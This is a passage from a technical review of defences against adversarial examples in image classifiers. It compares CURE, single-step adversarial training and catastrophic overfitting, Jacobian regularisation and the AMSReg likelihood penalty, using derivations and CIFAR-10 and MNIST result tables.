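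‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

to the loss, with z pointing along the FGSM direction. They applied it for 20 epochs to networks that had finished standard training. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies, with 20 PGD steps and a budget of 8/255 for the attack.

| Network and test images | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, under PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
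| WideResNet-28-10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, under PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE recovered 83% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training on the smaller network and 90% on the larger one. It needs two backward passes per step, compared with about ten for training with a strong attack. The robustness appears to be real, since raising the number of PGD steps to 100 reduced the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and its accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients.

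Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature is the main reason adversarial training works. Their experiment supports a causal role but doesn't fully isolate curvature, because a network can also reduce the CURE penalty by making the gradients small at both points. The slopes may therefore have fallen along with the curvature. The remaining gap between CURE and adversarial training could come from higher-order effects or, as they suggest, from poorly chosen settings.

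Low curvature in the loss is again only indirect evidence about log p(x). The loss is the log-sum-exp minus the correct logit, so its Hessian is the Hessian of log p(x) minus that of the correct logit. The loss has little curvature whenever these two Hessians are nearly equal. Both could still be large, although that would be unusual in a network whose logits sum to zero and don't differ much across the neighbourhood. The closer histograms of Lin and colleagues are more direct evidence that the curvature of log p(x) falls.

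### Catastrophic overfitting

Generating adversarial examples with ten PGD steps makes training take several times as much computation, so researchers have tried using only one step. A popular version, RS-FGSM, takes a single FGSM step from a random point within the perturbation budget. It can produce networks about as robust as those from multi-step training, but the robustness sometimes disappears abruptly. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply.

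*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which catastrophic overfitting happened around epoch 13. Accuracy under FGSM suddenly rose on both training and test images, while test accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. The network had overfitted to the attack rather than to its training images, since the improvement against FGSM carried over to new ones. The same thing happened when a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, replaced FGSM.

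Curvature explains how a network can resist FGSM but not PGD. Suppose the loss is 0.1 + 12t(1 − t), where t is the fraction of the full FGSM step. The loss is 0.1 at both ends of the step but 3.1 halfway. Plain FGSM always takes the full step, so training on its examples does not correct the high loss in between. PGD with a step of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255 first moves to t = 0.25, where the loss is already 2.35. The slope at the clean image is 12, from which the gradient-penalty formula would predict a worst-case loss of 12.1. Single-step training is supposed to reduce this slope, but the network has lowered its training loss by bending the loss surface instead. Real loss surfaces are more complicated than this curve, particularly with random starting points.

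Mirza and colleagues (2025) trained networks with RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In every epoch, they averaged E(x) − E(x*), the energy of a clean image minus that of its adversarial counterpart, over all training images. The two energies were similar at first. As soon as catastrophic overfitting set in, the difference grew sharply because the energy of most clean images rose far above that of the adversarial images. The networks then assigned a much higher likelihood to the FGSM images than to the real photographs. In undefended networks, by contrast, FGSM usually lowers the likelihood.

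Robust overfitting has the opposite effect, making adversarial training images less likely than clean ones. In both failures, the likelihood stops being flat in the direction of the training attack.

Mirza and colleagues (2025) also examined abnormal adversarial examples, which are perturbed training images with a lower loss than the originals. Earlier researchers had noticed that these become much more common when catastrophic overfitting begins, and one remedy penalises them directly. But Mirza and colleagues found that until shortly before catastrophic overfitting, training with this remedy produced almost as many abnormal examples as training without it. Abnormal examples from early in training had low energy and low loss, while those from just before catastrophic overfitting had high energy and their original images had a high loss. In multi-step training, abnormal examples always had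 low energy.

High energy was not a sufficient cause either. Mirza and colleagues added the high-energy term of Beadini and Masi's attack to RS-FGSM, so that the training attack also searched for points with high energy. A large enough weight on this term prevented the collapse, even though many abnormal examples had high energy and high loss. With a smaller weight, the network collapsed after producing far fewer of them. TRADES also produced many such examples without collapsing. When Mirza and colleagues attacked the same TRADES network with ordinary cross-entropy, the abnormal examples had low energy and low loss again. They concluded that abnormal examples are a symptom and that distorted decision boundaries are the cause.

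They then turned the energy difference into a regulariser, DER, which smooths the energy landscape during training. They report that it prevents catastrophic overfitting across several datasets and budgets, including large ones, and reduces robust overfitting in multi-step training. This is better evidence that flatness matters than a correlation between finished networks, because the researchers changed the landscape and robustness improved. However, it concerns flatness between an image and its adversarial counterpart, which Φ doesn't measure.

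## How Jacobian regularisation flattens the landscape

Unlike adversarial training, Jacobian regularisation penalises the slope of every logit, including any slope that all the logits share. A small Jacobian therefore guarantees a locally flat likelihood, but not robustness, which also depends on the margin.

### From the Taylor expansion to the penalty

To first order, a small perturbation δ changes the logits by Jδ:

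f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

Hoffman and colleagues derive their penalty, the sum of the squared entries of J, from this expansion. If the entries of δ are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², then to first order

average of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² = σ²‖J‖²

The Frobenius norm ‖J‖ measures how far random noise typically moves the logits. It also limits the worst case, because ‖Jδ‖ can't exceed ‖J‖·‖δ‖. With ten classes, the most harmful direction moves the logits by at least ‖J‖/√10 per unit of l2 distance, so the norm is at most about three times the worst-case slope.

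Training on noisy images might seem to be a cheaper way to get the same penalty. For a squared-error loss, it nearly is. Bauer and Müller (2025), in *Noise & Pattern*, cite a result by Bishop that adding Gaussian noise to the inputs is equivalent, up to second order, to adding σ²‖J‖² to the clean loss. Cross-entropy gives a different term. Write J_c for row c of the Jacobian, the slope of logit c. If the logits are piecewise linear, the noise adds approximately

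(σ²/2) Σ_c p_c ‖J_c − Jᵀp‖²

This term shrinks to zero as the network's predicted probability for one class approaches 1, whereas ‖J‖² does not. The difference may help explain why Goodfellow and colleagues gained so little from training on noisy digits, although their noise was too strong for a second-order approximation to be accurate.

The Jacobian penalty also settles the problem of logit shifts, at least at the training images. If J̄ is the average of the C rows, then

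‖J‖² = Σ_c ‖J_c − J̄‖² + C‖J̄‖²

The first term contains the differences between logit slopes, which determine how the class probabilities change. The second contains only the shared slope, which the penalty can push to zero without raising the cross-entropy.

### Bounds on the likelihood and the decision boundary

The slope of log p(x) is Jᵀp, the sum of the rows J_c weighted by their probabilities p_c. Its length is at most Σ_c p_c‖J_c‖, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most ‖p‖·‖J‖. No probability exceeds 1, so p_c² ≤ p_c and ‖p‖² ≤ Σ_c p_c = 1. Hence

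‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖ = ‖Jᵀp‖ ≤ ‖J‖

For example, take a network with two inputs and two classes whose Jacobian has rows (3, 0) and (0, 4). The Jacobian's norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. If both classes have a probability of 50%, the slope of log p(x) is (1.5, 2), with length 2.5. If the second class has a probability of 100%, the slope is (0, 4), with length 4.

A flat likelihood doesn't imply a small Jacobian. If the Jacobian has rows (3, 0) and (−3, 0) and the two classes have equal probabilities, the gradient of log p(x) is zero, but the gradient of the margin between the classes has length 6. A small Jacobian keeps both gradients small.

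Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, derived the corresponding bound for the margin. The gap between the correct logit y and another logit k has slope J_y − J_k, and

‖J_y − J_k‖² ≤ 2(‖J_y‖² + ‖J_k‖²) ≤ 2‖J‖²

The first inequality holds because the two sides differ by ‖J_y + J_k‖², which is never negative. The margin's slope is therefore at most √2 times ‖J‖. To first order, the distance to a decision boundary is the gap between the two logits divided by the slope of that gap, so

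l2 distance to the nearest boundary ≥ margin / (√2·‖J‖)

If the Jacobian has rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), the gradient of the gap between the two outputs is (3, −4). Its length is 5, and the upper bound on that length is 7.07. With a margin of 2, the decision boundary is 0.40 away, and the formula guarantees a distance of at least 0.28.

This guarantee applies only to the linear approximation of the network. It is also weak against the usual attacks on images. With a Jacobian norm of 4 and a margin of 2, it covers perturbations up to an l2 length of 0.35, but changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an l2 length of 1.74.

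### Smaller slopes or smaller logits

Training can reduce ‖J‖ without moving any decision boundary. Halving all the logits halves both the margin and the Jacobian, so their ratio stays the same. The likelihood becomes flatter, but an attacker needs the same perturbation as before to change the prediction.

To see how strongly the penalty favours this, suppose that training can only multiply the logits of a two-class network by a scale a. The logits sum to zero, and at a = 1 the margin is 2 and ‖J‖ is 5, which gives the margin a slope of 7.07. Training then minimises

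log(1 + exp(−2a)) + (λ/2)·25a²

Without the penalty, a would grow forever. With it, the best values are:

| λ | Scale a | Margin | Slope of log p(x) | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.87 | 3.73 | 6.29 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.97 | 2.62 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

The likelihood becomes nine times flatter between the first and last rows, but robustness does not improve. Real networks can also rearrange their slopes and move their boundaries, but a smaller Jacobian or a flatter likelihood is not proof that they have. To show that, we need to measure the distance to the boundary or the accuracy under attack.

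### From double backpropagation to a defence

Hoffman and colleagues trace the idea to double backpropagation, which Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced in 1991 to help networks generalise. Double backpropagation penalises the squared slope of the loss, which shrinks as the network becomes confident in the correct class. If the rows of J are (3, 0) and (0, 4) and the network gives the correct first class a probability of 99%, the squared slope of the loss is 0.0025, while ‖J‖² is still 25.

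By the same account, Gu and Rigazio proposed the Jacobian penalty as a defence against adversarial examples in 2014. They thought it would take too much computation, so they penalised the Jacobian of each layer instead. Later researchers claimed that this substitute lowered clean accuracy and barely improved robustness. In 2017, Sokolić and colleagues implemented the full penalty to improve generalisation, but the computation required grew in proportion to the number of classes. Varga and colleagues avoided this growth in the same year by using random projections. Jakubovitz and Giryes report that Varga and colleagues also found that penalising the slopes of the logits improved generalisation more than penalising the slopes of the class probabilities.

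Jakubovitz and Giryes then tested the penalty as a defence. They first trained each network normally, then added the penalty in a second phase. On MNIST, this gave slightly better accuracy and robustness than using the penalty from the start. They used DeepFool to estimate each image's distance to the nearest decision boundary, and divided the l2 length of the perturbation it found by the l2 length of the image. The table gives the average of this ratio, and a higher value means a more robust network.

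| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST perturbation | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.08% | 20.7% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 22.4% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Penalty on the slope of the loss | 99.25% | 23.4% | 88.56% | 1.43% |
| Penalty on differences between logit slopes | 98.64% | 29.0% | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 98.44% | 34.2% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
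| Jacobian regularisation and adversarial training | 98.00% | 36.3% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distance from inputs to the decision boundary without lowering clean accuracy. Rescaling the logits can't explain this increase, because it leaves that distance unchanged.

The comparison with the penalty on differences is harder to interpret. Summed over all pairs of classes, the squared differences equal 2C times the first term in the decomposition of ‖J‖². The main difference between the two penalties is therefore that the penalty on differences omits the shared slope, which has no effect on the decision boundary. The advantage of Jacobian regularisation in the table probably comes from the strength or exact form of the penalty. The MNIST figures for the two rival penalties come from networks trained with them from the start. With a second phase of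 training for all three, the rivals reached 24.0% and 30.0%, which leaves the order unchanged.

Adversarial training hardly increased the distance on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the version used was weak. Jakubovitz and Giryes tested the defences with DeepFool, FGSM and JSMA, an attack that changes one pixel at a time, but not with PGD. Jacobian regularisation did better than the other single defences under FGSM. Under JSMA, it did best on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it did worse than the penalty on the loss slope. Jakubovitz and Giryes point out that their penalty controls l2 distance, whereas JSMA tries to change as few pixels as possible.

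They also measured the Jacobian at clean MNIST images and at the images that DeepFool produced from them:

| Training | Average ‖J‖, clean images | Average ‖J‖, DeepFool images |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.140 | 0.188 |
| Adversarial training | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 0.032 | 0.055 |

The penalty acts only at the training images, but it also reduced the slopes at attacked images. The norm still rose by about 75% between the clean and attacked images, whereas it hardly rose in the adversarially trained network. DeepFool had to move images further to fool the regularised network, which may explain part of the difference.

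These measurements are better evidence of a smoother neighbourhood than Jakubovitz and Giryes' theoretical argument that Jacobian regularisation lowers the curvature of the decision boundary. Their argument uses products of each logit's first derivatives to approximate its second derivatives. But their MNIST network uses ReLU units, so its logits are piecewise linear and the true second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even where these products are large.

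### Estimating the norm with random projections

One backward pass from a single logit returns one row of J. Computing ‖J‖² exactly therefore takes ten passes for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues avoid this by combining the logits with a random unit vector v of C entries:

‖J‖² = C × average of ‖vᵀJ‖² over all directions of v

The vector v has C entries, so each squared entry averages 1/C, by the same reasoning as for random directions in image space. Products of two different entries average zero. The average of ‖vᵀJ‖² is therefore ‖J‖²/C, and multiplying by the factor C gives ‖J‖².

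The algorithm takes a mini-batch of images, their logits and a number of projections, and works as follows:

1. Set a running total to zero.
2. For each image, draw C numbers from a standard normal distribution.
3. Divide the C numbers by the length of the vector they form. This gives a unit vector v with a uniformly random direction.
4. Multiply each logit by the matching entry of v, and add up the products over the whole mini-batch to get a single number.
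5. Backpropagate from this number to the pixels. The gradient for each image is its own vᵀJ, provided that its logits don't depend on the other images in the mini-batch.
6. Compute C·‖vᵀJ‖² for each image, average over the mini-batch, divide by the number of projections and add the result to the total.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the remaining projections.
8. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights, and return the total and its gradient.

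For the Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), a unit vector has the form v = (cos θ, sin θ), so vᵀJ = (3 cos θ, 4 sin θ). Its squared length is 9 cos²θ + 16 sin²θ. Both cos²θ and sin²θ average ½, so the mean is 12.5, and multiplying by C = 2 gives 25, which is exactly ‖J‖². A single projection gives an estimate between 18 and 32, with a standard deviation of about 4.9.

Equation 8 in the paper, which defines the sampled estimate, omits the factor C that the algorithm includes. The formula as printed would converge to 12.5 in this example. With ten classes, implementing it literally makes the penalty ten times weaker than intended, so a λ of 0.01 acts like 0.001. Lin and colleagues repeat the formula without the factor. The omission matters when someone copies a value of λ into another implementation, but it doesn't affect comparisons between values of λ within the same implementation.

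Hoffman and colleagues prove that the variance of an estimate from one projection, divided by its squared mean, is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2). For ten classes this bound is 1.5, so the standard deviation for one image can reach 122% of the true value. Averaging over a mini-batch of 100 reduces this to about 12% if the images have similar Jacobian norms. On MNIST, training with one projection gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as training with the exact penalty.

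With one projection, training took about 1.3 times as long as standard training on MNIST. The largest observed increase was a factor of about 2, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both are much faster than adversarial training with ten PGD steps.

### The results of Hoffman and colleagues

With λ = 0.01, the penalty reduced the Jacobian norm on MNIST from 32.9 to 1.1, while test accuracy barely changed, from 98.9% to 99.0%. The table compares the penalty with weight decay and with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The MNIST network is a version of LeNet, and the CIFAR-10 network is DDNet, which Lin and colleagues also used.

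| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST ‖J‖ | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ‖J‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three combined | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

Weight decay alone reduced the norm by a factor of about seven on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues don't mention weight decay, so their undefended networks may have had steeper landscapes than many ordinary classifiers.

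Hoffman and colleagues also plotted the predicted class on random planes through test images. The MNIST network without regularisation had ragged decision boundaries. Weight decay made them smoother but didn't reliably move them away from the image, whereas Jacobian regularisation pushed them outwards. Of the regularisers they compared on MNIST, the Jacobian penalty was also the most effective against random noise. Like the DeepFool distances, these results indicate that the penalty did more than shrink the network's logits.

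The deliberate attacks were PGD, with steps of 1/255 and a budget of 32/255 on MNIST, and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The graphs show that under both attacks, accuracy was higher with Jacobian regularisation alone than with adversarial training alone, and highest with the two combined.

The adversarial training in this comparison was weak, though. It used single FGSM steps with an amplitude drawn at random between 0 and 0.01, so even its largest training perturbation was less than a twelfth of the PGD budget in the test. The experiment shows that Jacobian regularisation beats this mild form of adversarial training, but not that it beats the method of Mądry and colleagues. Lin and colleagues later found that adversarial training with ten PGD steps beat Jacobian regularisation.

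In an appendix, Hoffman and colleagues repeat the experiments on CIFAR-10 with the MNIST settings and no further tuning. Jacobian regularisation again helped against random noise and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Combining it with adversarial training gave mixed results against PGD at perturbations strong enough to cause many errors. They suggest that PGD may have overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example. In their tests, the Carlini–Wagner attack generally found the closest adversarial examples, followed by PGD, FGSM and random noise, so its results are more informative than those from PGD.

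Hoffman and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, once at each of three penalty strengths and once without the penalty. The penalty improved accuracy under both attacks but brought no visible gain against random noise. This is surprising, because the penalty measures the average response to noise. They suppose that the network already resisted noise well. Another possible reason is that random noise has to be very large to change a label, and the Jacobian at the clean image is a poor predictor of the logits that far away.

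### Stronger penalties

Lin and colleagues trained a series of DDNets on CIFAR-10 with increasing values of λ. In their graph, a larger λ brings Φ closer to zero and raises accuracy under five-step PGD. Landscape plots around individual images become flatter as well, for both DDNet and ResNet-18. Their tables give results for one value of λ per dataset:

| Network and dataset | λ | Φ, standard | Φ, Jacobian | Clean accuracy, Jacobian | PGD accuracy, Jacobian |
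|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | −13,036 | −1,693 | 86.06% | 18.31% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | −13,974 | −1,945 | 82.28% | 14.73% |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 0.01 | −9,436 | −1,695 | 88.76% | 34.71% |
| ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | 0.01 | −12,953 | −822 | 91.04% | 45.37% |

Jacobian regularisation made the slopes of log p(x) 6 to 16 times smaller and raised PGD accuracy, which was below 2% in all four undefended networks. The histograms of log p(x) for clean and randomly perturbed images also moved closer together in the regularised DDNet. The penalty doesn't target peaks directly, because log p(x) has no slope at the top of a smooth peak. But it constrains each logit separately, and Jakubovitz and Giryes's measurements suggest that its effect extends beyond the images it acts on.

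The relation between λ, flatness and robustness can't continue indefinitely. With an extremely large λ, the cheapest solution is a network whose logits are constant. Its Φ is exactly zero, but it gives every image the same label. Jakubovitz and Giryes reached the point where a stronger penalty stops helping. Their λ multiplies the norm rather than its square, so its values don't correspond to those of Lin and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 they found:

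| λ | Clean accuracy | Average DeepFool perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| 0.1 | 89.16% | 2.69% |
| 0.5 | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| 2 | 86.30% | 4.83% |
| 5 | 81.46% | 4.60% |

On MNIST, robustness peaked at λ = 0.1, where clean accuracy was 98.44%. At λ = 1, accuracy fell to 95.24% and the average perturbation was slightly smaller than at the peak. Hoffman and colleagues saw a similar trade-off as robustness rose, but they could typically double the distance to the nearest adversarial example before clean accuracy fell much.

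### Other norms and layer-wise penalties

The Frobenius norm adds up the squared effects of all pixel values on all logits. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, penalise only the pixel value with the largest effect, measured by the length of the vector of its slopes across all the logits. The penalty is the square of this length, which they call the two-to-infinity norm because they write the Jacobian with pixel values as rows.

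The method estimates the length of the Jacobian's longest column, where each column corresponds to one pixel value, without storing the full matrix. It multiplies the Jacobian by its transpose and by vectors of random signs, which gives a noisy estimate of each column's squared length. It then picks the column with the largest estimate and computes its length exactly.

They trained WideResNet-16-10 networks on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and averaged each result over three runs. The table gives accuracy under PGD with only two steps:

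| Penalty | CIFAR-100, PGD accuracy | TinyImageNet, PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 20.2% |
| Frobenius norm | 13.3% | 20.7% |
| Two-to-infinity norm | 14.5% | 23.4% |

These gains are small, and the attack was mild, since even networks trained without a penalty kept a fair amount of their accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the Frobenius penalty lowered accuracy under FGSM from 24.4% to 23.5%.

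The new penalty favours spreading a logit's slope over many pixels, which helps an l-infinity attacker. If one logit has slopes (2, 0, 0, 0) with respect to four pixel values, both the Frobenius and two-to-infinity norms are 2. If the slopes are (1, 1, 1, 1), the Frobenius norm is still 2 but the two-to-infinity norm is 1. An attacker who may change every pixel value by ε can move the logit by 2ε in the first case and by 4ε in the second. The measured improvement must therefore come from lower slopes overall or from some other effect of the penalty.

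*DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) returns to the layer-wise approach. It penalises the squared Frobenius norm of each layer's own Jacobian, which is the sum over units of the squared length of the unit's weight vector times the squared slope of its activation function. Computing this penalty needs no backward pass to the pixels, and the product of the layers' norms is an upper bound on the norm of the whole network's Jacobian. But the bound can be loose, so the penalty may restrict layers whose effects would cancel out later.

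Martnishn compared six training methods in 960 runs, using small fully connected networks with two or three hidden layers on eight datasets of images, text, tables and heart signals. Average accuracy was 76.70% with DREG and 76.27% without regularisation. DREG's advantages over dropout and spectral normalisation, another layer-wise method, were not statistically significant. Some of the datasets were noisy, but the noise in MNIST consisted of wrong training labels, not perturbed images. The experiments included no adversarial attacks, and Martnishn warns against extending the results to them.

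An earlier experiment by Jakubovitz and Giryes gives some reason to doubt penalties on single layers. They moved the penalty from the logits to the output of an earlier layer and let the later weights train freely. On MNIST, the average DeepFool perturbation fell from 34.2% to 28.2% when they moved the penalty back one layer, and to 23.2% when they moved it back two. They explain that the later layers, no longer penalised, could compensate by amplifying small differences. DREG limits this by penalising many layers at once, but nobody has yet tested whether that is enough to stop an attacker.

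## Training the likelihood directly: does a flatter landscape bring robustness?

Adversarial training and Jacobian regularisation flatten log p(x) as a by-product, but they also change much else in the network. To test whether flatness itself brings robustness, Lin and colleagues designed AMSReg, a penalty on the slope of log p(x) named after the approximate mass score. Networks trained with AMSReg had flatter landscapes than those trained with either defence, but they were much less robust than adversarially trained ones.

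### The AMSReg penalty

The slope of log p(x) with respect to pixel value i is Σ_c p_c J_ci, a sum of C numbers, one per class. For any C numbers v_c, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (Σ_c v_c)² ≤ C Σ_c v_c². Setting v_c = p_c J_ci and adding up over all pixel values gives

‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖² = Σ_i (Σ_c p_c J_ci)² ≤ C Σ_i Σ_c (p_c J_ci)² = C‖Jʷ(x)‖²

Row c of the weighted Jacobian Jʷ is p_c J_c, the slope of logit c multiplied by the probability of class c. If the Jacobian has rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) and the two classes are equally probable, the weighted rows are (1.5, 0) and (0, 2). The squared slope of log p(x) is then 6.25, and the bound is 2 × 6.25 = 12.5.

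AMSReg adds the squared norm of Jʷ to the usual loss and leaves out the constant C, which the coefficient μ can absorb:

L(θ, x, y) + (μ/2)·‖Jʷ(x)‖²

Since ‖Jʷ‖² = Σ_c p_c²‖J_c‖², AMSReg weights the squared slope of each logit by the squared probability of its class, whereas Jacobian regularisation gives every logit a weight of 1. For the cat photograph with logits of 5, 3 and eight zeros, the AMSReg weights are 0.71 for cat, 0.013 for dog and 0.00003 for each other class. A network can therefore lower the penalty by flattening a logit or by making its class less probable, which also lowers the cross-entropy if the class is wrong.

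Lin and colleagues penalise the bound because training on the exact slope would require double backpropagation, which they consider inefficient. This reason is not very convincing, because AMSReg also differentiates an input gradient with respect to the weights. It reuses the random-projection algorithm of Hoffman and colleagues, multiplying each entry of the random vector by the probability of its class. Computing the exact slope would need one backward pass from the log-sum-exp to the pixels and no random vectors.

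The bound has another advantage, though. A suitable logit shift can reduce the exact slope to zero without changing any class probability, but no shift can reduce ‖Jʷ‖² to zero unless all logits have the same slope, in which case the class probabilities are locally constant.

### Flattest but not most robust

Lin and colleagues compared only networks with similar accuracy on clean images. The table gives all their results. The attack column lists the PGD budget, the number of steps and the step size. A Φ closer to zero means a flatter landscape.

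| Network and dataset | Attack | Training | Φ | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDNet, CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 5 × 2/255 | No defence | −13,036 | 91.45% | 1.7% |
| | | Adversarial, ε = 3/255 | −2,066 | 85.90% | 45.71% |
| | | Jacobian, λ = 0.05 | −1,693 | 86.06% | 18.31% |
| | | AMSReg, μ = 1.0 | −769 | 85.45% | 20.78% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 5 × 2/255 | No defence | −13,974 | 94.69% | 0.1% |
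| | | Adversarial, ε = 3/255 | −1,055 | 85.32% | 57.48% |
| | | Jacobian, λ = 0.05 | −1,945 | 82.28% | 14.73% |
| | | AMSReg, μ = 1.0 | −660 | 86.94% | 11.07% |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 25/255, 10 × 6.25/255 | No defence | −9,436 | 91.53% | 0.0% |
| | | Adversarial, ε = 10/255 | −1,504 | 89.35% | 62.64% |
| | | Jacobian, λ = 0.01 | −1,695 | 88.76% | 34.71% |
| | | AMSReg, μ = 0.5 | −378 | 89.51% | 34.04% |
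| ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | 25/255, 10 × 6.25/255 | No defence | −12,953 | 93.75% | 0.1% |
| | | Adversarial, ε = 10/255 | −1,258 | 91.64% | 65.24% |
| | | Jacobian, λ = 0.01 | −822 | 91.04% | 45.37% |
| | | AMSReg, μ = 0.5 | −483 | 91.29% | 46.06% |

In all four settings, AMSReg gave the flattest landscape but adversarial training gave the highest PGD accuracy. The contrast was sharpest for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Its slopes were 1.6 times smaller with AMSReg than with adversarial training, but its PGD accuracy was 11.07% with AMSReg and 57.48% with adversarial training.

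The extra flatness from AMSReg also brought little robustness compared with Jacobian regularisation. AMSReg's slopes were 1.7 to 4.5 times smaller, but its PGD accuracy differed by only −3.7 to +2.5 percentage points. The 3.7-point loss was in the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the Jacobian-regularised network also had 4.7 points lower clean accuracy than the AMSReg one. The Jacobian-regularised network may therefore have been more robust because its penalty was stronger relative to AMSReg's.

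There are four settings with three defended networks within each, which gives twelve pairwise comparisons. The flatter network was more robust in only four of them.

This looks very different from the pattern within each defence, where flatness and PGD accuracy rose together as the defence became stronger. The strength setting can raise both even if neither causes the other, and comparing different defences removes that shared influence. The published results include only one strength of AMSReg per dataset, so they don't show whether flatness and robustness also rise together as AMSReg becomes stronger.

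Compared with no defence, AMSReg made the slopes 17 to 27 times smaller and raised PGD accuracy from at most 1.7% to between 11% and 46%. The attacks were short, so the true robustness may be lower. Even if the gain is real, the flatter likelihood may not be the cause, because the penalty also reduces the slope of the correct logit, which is part of the slope of the margin.

### Random directions and attack directions

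To explain the gap in robustness, Lin and colleagues plotted the landscape of DDNets trained on CIFAR-10 along one FGSM direction and one random direction. Both regularisers flattened the landscape well along the random direction, AMSReg slightly more than the Jacobian penalty. Neither flattened it nearly as much as adversarial training did along the FGSM direction, even though the Jacobian penalty in this plot was twice as strong as in the table. They suggest this difference might explain the gap, and leave the design of a regulariser for attack directions to future work.

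The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a few plots, with no measurements over the test set. The explanation also needs some refinement, because Φ is the length of the full gradient, and the slope in any direction can't exceed that. The DDNet's gradients were on average 2.7 times shorter with AMSReg than with adversarial training.

With AMSReg, the likelihood could still change more along the FGSM direction if the shorter gradient is more closely aligned with that direction, or if the gradient grows as an attack moves the image. Random planes would mostly not show this growth. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss, so a difference in how fast the gradient grows seems likely. Lin and colleagues measured neither the alignment nor the growth.

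### A flat likelihood around a steep margin

The weights in AMSReg suggest how a network's likelihood could be flat at an image but steep along the path to an adversarial example. The explanation below is derived from the formulas, not measured in trained networks.

Take a network with one input value and two classes. At a photograph of a cat, it gives cat a probability of 0.98 and dog a probability of 0.02. The cat logit has a slope of 0.1 and the dog logit has a slope of −5. Then

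slope of log p(x) = 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × (−5) = −0.002

slope of the margin = 0.1 − (−5) = 5.1

The likelihood is almost perfectly flat, but a small decrease in the input quickly reduces the margin. Jacobian regularisation would penalise this network heavily, since ‖J‖² is 0.01 + 25 = 25.01. AMSReg multiplies the 25 from the dog logit by 0.02², or 0.0004, so ‖Jʷ‖² is only about 0.02.

If the logits are linear, one can follow the likelihood as an attacker lowers the input value:

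| Decrease in input | Probability of cat | Relative likelihood | Steepness of log p(x) | ‖Jʷ‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 93% | +0.03 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 79% | +0.16 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 0.76 | 50% | +0.60 | 2.45 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 23% | +1.35 | 3.83 | 14.8 |

The likelihood gets steeper as dog becomes more probable, because the steep dog logit then contributes more to the average. The AMSReg penalty would be hundreds of times larger at the decision boundary than at the photograph, but training computes it only at the photograph. Adversarial training computes the loss at the attacked image, where the steep dog logit increases it.

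This network's combination of a flat likelihood and a steep margin depends on a shift in both logits, whose slopes average −2.45. If the logits had to sum to zero, their slopes would be equal and opposite, and a confident two-class network could not have this combination. A network with three or more classes still could. Suppose the slopes are 0.1 for cat, −5 for dog and 4.9 for truck, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The slopes sum to zero and log p(x) has a slope of about 0.1, but the margin between cat and dog has a slope of 5.1.

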